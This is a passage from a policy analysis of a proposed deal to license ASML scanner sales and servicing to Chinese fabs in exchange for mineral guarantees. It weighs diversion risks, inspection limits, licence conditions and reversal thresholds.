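The result depends mainly on the share that China could not have made otherwise. The 10% figure for that share is a guess, but there are good reasons to think the share is small. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the next limit on Chinese AI chips, so many extra dies would sit in storage until there was memory for them. Memory may become less scarce by 2029. If CXMT reaches the 100,000 HBM wafers a month that analysts forecast for 2028, it could supply enough memory for about 4 million Ascend 950DTs a year,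 even at its 2026 yields. But eleven scanners could print all the dies for those chips, and China already has about 340.

The high case therefore holds only if China's existing scanners cannot do the work. They might be in use for memory and mature chips, or have drifted out of alignment because ASML could no longer maintain them. This makes servicing the more important half of the proposal. If a service ban would have cut Chinese AI chip output by a fifth for one year, avoiding that loss would preserve about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times the yearly gain in the middle case. The licences would cover only fabs that declare 28 nm production, but a few well-maintained scanners in such a fab could expose many wafers for an advanced fab next door.

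### Gains, losses and timing

In the low and middle cases, the chip controls would work almost as well as before. In the high case, refusing to sell China H200s would hold back a much smaller share of its new computing power.

ASML would sell more in China, but its total sales might not rise while other customers want every scanner it can make. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft's figures imply a price of about $73 million per scanner, so 90 would bring in about $6.5 billion. Servicing is a clearer gain, because no other company can replace ASML's service. IO+ gives the usual estimate of service revenue, $1–1.5 billion. American toolmakers could sell etching and deposition machines for the same production lines only if the exemption also covered their tools.

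Mineral buyers would get a guarantee much longer than their current two-month extensions, but shorter than the three years it can take to find a new supplier. Military suppliers would gain only if Beijing also lifted its separate ban on sales to them.

The deal would hardly change the risk of an attack on Taiwan. It would make fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona wait longer for scanners, since 90 machines are nearly a quarter of what ASML plans to build in 2027 and 2028. In the high case, China would also be in a stronger position if a conflict stopped TSMC's output.

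Minerals would arrive from the first month, but a scanner approved in January 2027 would probably not contribute to its first accelerators until June 2028, and the mineral guarantee would end that December. Most of the American gain would therefore come during the two-year guarantee, and most of the risk after it. Washington could reduce this imbalance by asking for a large mineral stockpile before the first scanner shipped, or by releasing a few machines after each mineral delivery.

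### Why a declared node is weak evidence

A declared node is the name a fab gives its process, and the same scanner can serve several processes. For example, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart one of SMIC's newest phone chips to work out how its fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, were made. SMIC probably used a scanner to print a pattern that repeats every 128 nm, then used deposition and etching to divide that spacing by four, leaving fins about 32 nm apart. An immersion scanner prints patterns at least as fine for ordinary 28 nm chips. The advanced chip needs more accurate alignment and many more steps, but not a different type of scanner.

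A chipmaker can also rename a process without changing it. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) recount in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* how a 2023 US rule changed how the half-pitch of memory chips is calculated, which put CXMT's process just outside the controls. CXMT also began calling the process 19 nm, having earlier called it 17 and 18.5 nm.

Washington has already tried a licence test based on the process node. When it put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it set a presumption of denial for licences covering tools needed to make chips at 10 nm or below, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Government Blacklists Chinese Chip-Maker SMIC*. SMIC still went on to make the 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 phone, which CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls a legitimate breakthrough. The test probably slowed SMIC, but it let through machines that were useful both above and below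 the 10 nm threshold.

Even an honest declaration can go out of date. Hua Hong mostly makes mature chips and was under no trade sanctions when reports emerged in March 2026 that it could make 7 nm chips. The following month, the Commerce Department sent letters ordering Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to stop selling equipment to several Hua Hong facilities, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026). The letters stopped new American shipments, but Hua Hong kept the tools it already had.

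### Tools and wafers that move next door

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track for carrying wafers between two SMIC fabs. In October 2024, one fab was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other could import most tools because it ran older processes. They infer that the fabs shared equipment. They do not document any particular wafer crossing, but SMIC had little reason to build the track unless it meant to use it.

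A bridge between two fabs makes diversion hard to detect because the advanced fab can send its wafers across for one difficult layer and take them back without moving any machines. Fabs without a bridge can move the tools instead. Patel and colleagues say that a supplier can deliver equipment to a warehouse and the buyer can later install it in any fab. Etching machines are easier to move than scanners, which need months of tuning after a move.

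US enforcement cases confirm that tools reach SMIC through other companies. *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the US government put two Chinese firms on the Entity List for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC's fabs. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, found that almost every case in a wave of US export penalties in early 2026 involved shipments to SMIC. These cases don't show what share of tools is diverted, since they include only the shipments that investigators found.

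Patel and colleagues conclude that export rules should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. That is a sensible starting point for fabs that share an owner or a site, but it goes too far for an isolated, foreign-owned plant. Lawmakers hope that the MATCH Act's limits on affiliates will stop the five named companies from buying equipment for older facilities and later moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

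### What inspections can establish

IAPS notes that American officials need permission from Chinese state authorities to inspect a fab in China. Some export licences also require an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Beijing can therefore influence both the paperwork before a sale and the inspection after it.

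Pressure has improved access for end-use checks before. In October 2022, BIS began automatically considering companies for its restricted lists if their government prevented a check, as Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* explains. Two months later, a senior Commerce official said the Chinese ministry had become more forthcoming but warned that the change might not last, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

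The numbers fit his account. BIS selected 62 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment in fiscal 2022, 238 in fiscal 2023 and 174 in fiscal 2024. The end of China's pandemic travel limits probably also contributed to the increase after fiscal 2022.

These figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which also found serious problems inside BIS. Over five years, BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports for checks, or about one in 14,600. It never carried out 23 of those checks and failed to close another 76 on time. Half of those 76 stayed open for more than a year. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them.

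Ninety scanners would be much easier to check than millions of parcels. Checking each scanner twice a year would take 180 checks, slightly more than BIS selected for all of China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, though an inspector could check several scanners in one trip. BIS would need more staff, and the Dutch government would need its own right to inspect the machines it licensed.

Inspectors visiting a fab can check a scanner's serial number to confirm that it is still in the right building, but they would learn much less about the wafers it exposed last month, particularly if the fab knew they were coming. They would learn more from the machine's records and the fab's photomasks, the patterned plates used to print chip designs, but a chipmaker would resist showing its customers' designs to foreign officials.

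### What the other conditions can do

**Limits by technical performance.** The American Enterprise Institute wants Congress to control scanners by measurable properties, such as optics width and alignment accuracy. BIS would no longer have to judge what a buyer intends. Such limits work well for keeping out better models. The NXT:1980i aligns layers to within about 2.5 nm and the NXT:2100i to within 1.5 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography Restrictions*.

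A limit on machine performance works badly for separating 28 nm from 7 nm production, because ASML's NXT:1980i scanner can do both. A limit strict enough to exclude the 1980i would leave little to sell except the outdated NXT:1965Ci, which ASML may no longer have all the parts to build. Fabs can also improve a machine after delivery. In 2024 BIS restricted software that adapts scanners for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own.

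A licence could at least name the exact model and configuration it covers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the January 2026 policy on AI chips similarly covers only products already on sale in the United States. The same condition for scanners would stop suppliers from designing an improved version for China.

Limiting the exemption to named plants keeps new shell companies from using it. The licence-free status that Samsung and SK Hynix lost at the end of 2025 also applied to named plants. The best candidates have no advanced fab nearby, no bridge for moving wafers to another building, and an owner that could lose business outside China. Chinese state-owned fabs would have less reason than Samsung and SK Hynix to fear losing a place on the list.

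Regulators can enforce a cap on the number of scanners fairly easily, because one company makes most of them and each costs tens of millions of dollars. A cap would slow the long-term growth of China's fleet, but it would do little against diversion, since two or three scanners could make all the exposures for Huawei's 2026 die target.

Like the yearly licences for the Korean memory plants, annual renewal gives Washington a regular chance to end the easing. Buyers would respond by ordering as many machines as possible in the first year. Renewal therefore needs a quarterly cap on deliveries, so that most of the 90 scanners don't arrive before the first review.

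**Tying servicing to compliance** is probably the most useful condition, because it still matters after the machines arrive. ASML could stop maintaining scanners if a fab refused an inspection or sent wafers to a restricted neighbour. The penalty should cover every fab the chipmaker owns, or it could sacrifice one site to help another. The threat would weaken as local engineers learned to do the maintenance themselves. Sales contracts should also state that service ends if the licence does, which might give ASML some protection from China's penalties for obeying foreign sanctions.

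The controls could return automatically if the licences lapsed unless officials confirmed every six months that the conditions still held. Officials would then have to justify continuing the deal rather than ending it. The trigger for ending it must be easy to observe, such as a refused inspection, because a trigger like "evidence of advanced production" would lead to months of argument. The 2022 policy on blocked checks is a limited precedent, since it guaranteed only that BIS would consider listing a company. Restoring the controls automatically would also not bring back scanners that had already been installed.

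Without Dutch cooperation, Washington can restore a limit on ASML's sales only by using the foreign direct product rule against an ally. The Dutch licence would have to lapse under the same conditions as the American one, and Japan would have to apply the same terms to Nikon. Otherwise Beijing could keep China's access to the equipment by persuading one government to delay.

### Signs to watch and thresholds for reversal

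The thresholds below fit the example of 90 scanners over two years. They are judgements, and a different deal would need different numbers.

| Sign | Source | Delay | Return to the old limits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography imports | Monthly Chinese customs data | About three weeks after the month ends | Chinese-owned fabs import more than 30 immersion scanners in six months |
| Toolmakers' China sales | Quarterly company results | Two to seven weeks after the quarter ends | ASML's China revenue exceeds €2.4 billion, its 2025 average, for two quarters running |
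| SMIC's capacity and yield | Company results, analysts, industry sources | Weeks for total capacity, often months for yield | One source's estimate of 7 nm capacity rises by half in a year, or two sources put yield above 60% |
| Chip teardowns | TechInsights, SemiAnalysis | Seven months or more | A chip at 16 nm or finer comes from a company licensed only for 28 nm |
| Huawei shipments | Analysts, customers' announcements | Three months to a year | Shipments pass 3 million accelerators a year, twice the 2026 estimate |
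| Mineral licences | Chinese customs data, American buyers | Days to a few weeks | US buyers receive less than 80% of the agreed amount for two months running |

Customs figures are the quickest check on scanner numbers. They combine different types of lithography machines, so an analyst has to use the average price to estimate how many are immersion models, then subtract imports by Samsung and SK Hynix. The figures also exclude scanners that China makes itself.

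ASML's results can confirm the trend, but a single quarter is weak evidence because China's share of the company's equipment sales fluctuates. It was 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 14% in the second and 23% in the third.

SMIC reports its total capacity but not its 7 nm capacity or its yield. Outside estimates of its advanced capacity differ by a factor of three, so comparing an old figure from one source with a new figure from another could cause a false alarm.

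A teardown gives firmer evidence about a process, but the evidence comes late. The CXMT memory in one of the phones that Ahmad and Wagner examined was packaged in November 2025, and their article appeared in June 2026. A teardown can also identify the foundry that made a chip more easily than the particular fab. It could expose a company that falsely claims to make nothing finer than 28 nm, but it could not show which SMIC fab had made a 7 nm die.

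Huawei's shipments can be misleading because they may come from old stock. The Decoder reports that Huawei was using up dies from TSMC in 2024 and 2025. It also matters which version of the chip Huawei ships. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is about two-thirds of the 240,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. If Huawei filled that order quickly and still supplied its other customers, memory would be less scarce than it seems, and extra dies would matter more.

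Evidence from finished chips arrives too late to protect a two-year deal. If a diverted scanner was first used to make accelerators in June 2028, a teardown might reveal it in January 2029, a month after the mineral guarantee expired. Imports, refused inspections and missed mineral deliveries should therefore each be enough to end the licences. The chip evidence is more useful for deciding whether to renew the deal and for correcting the 10% assumption in the middle case.
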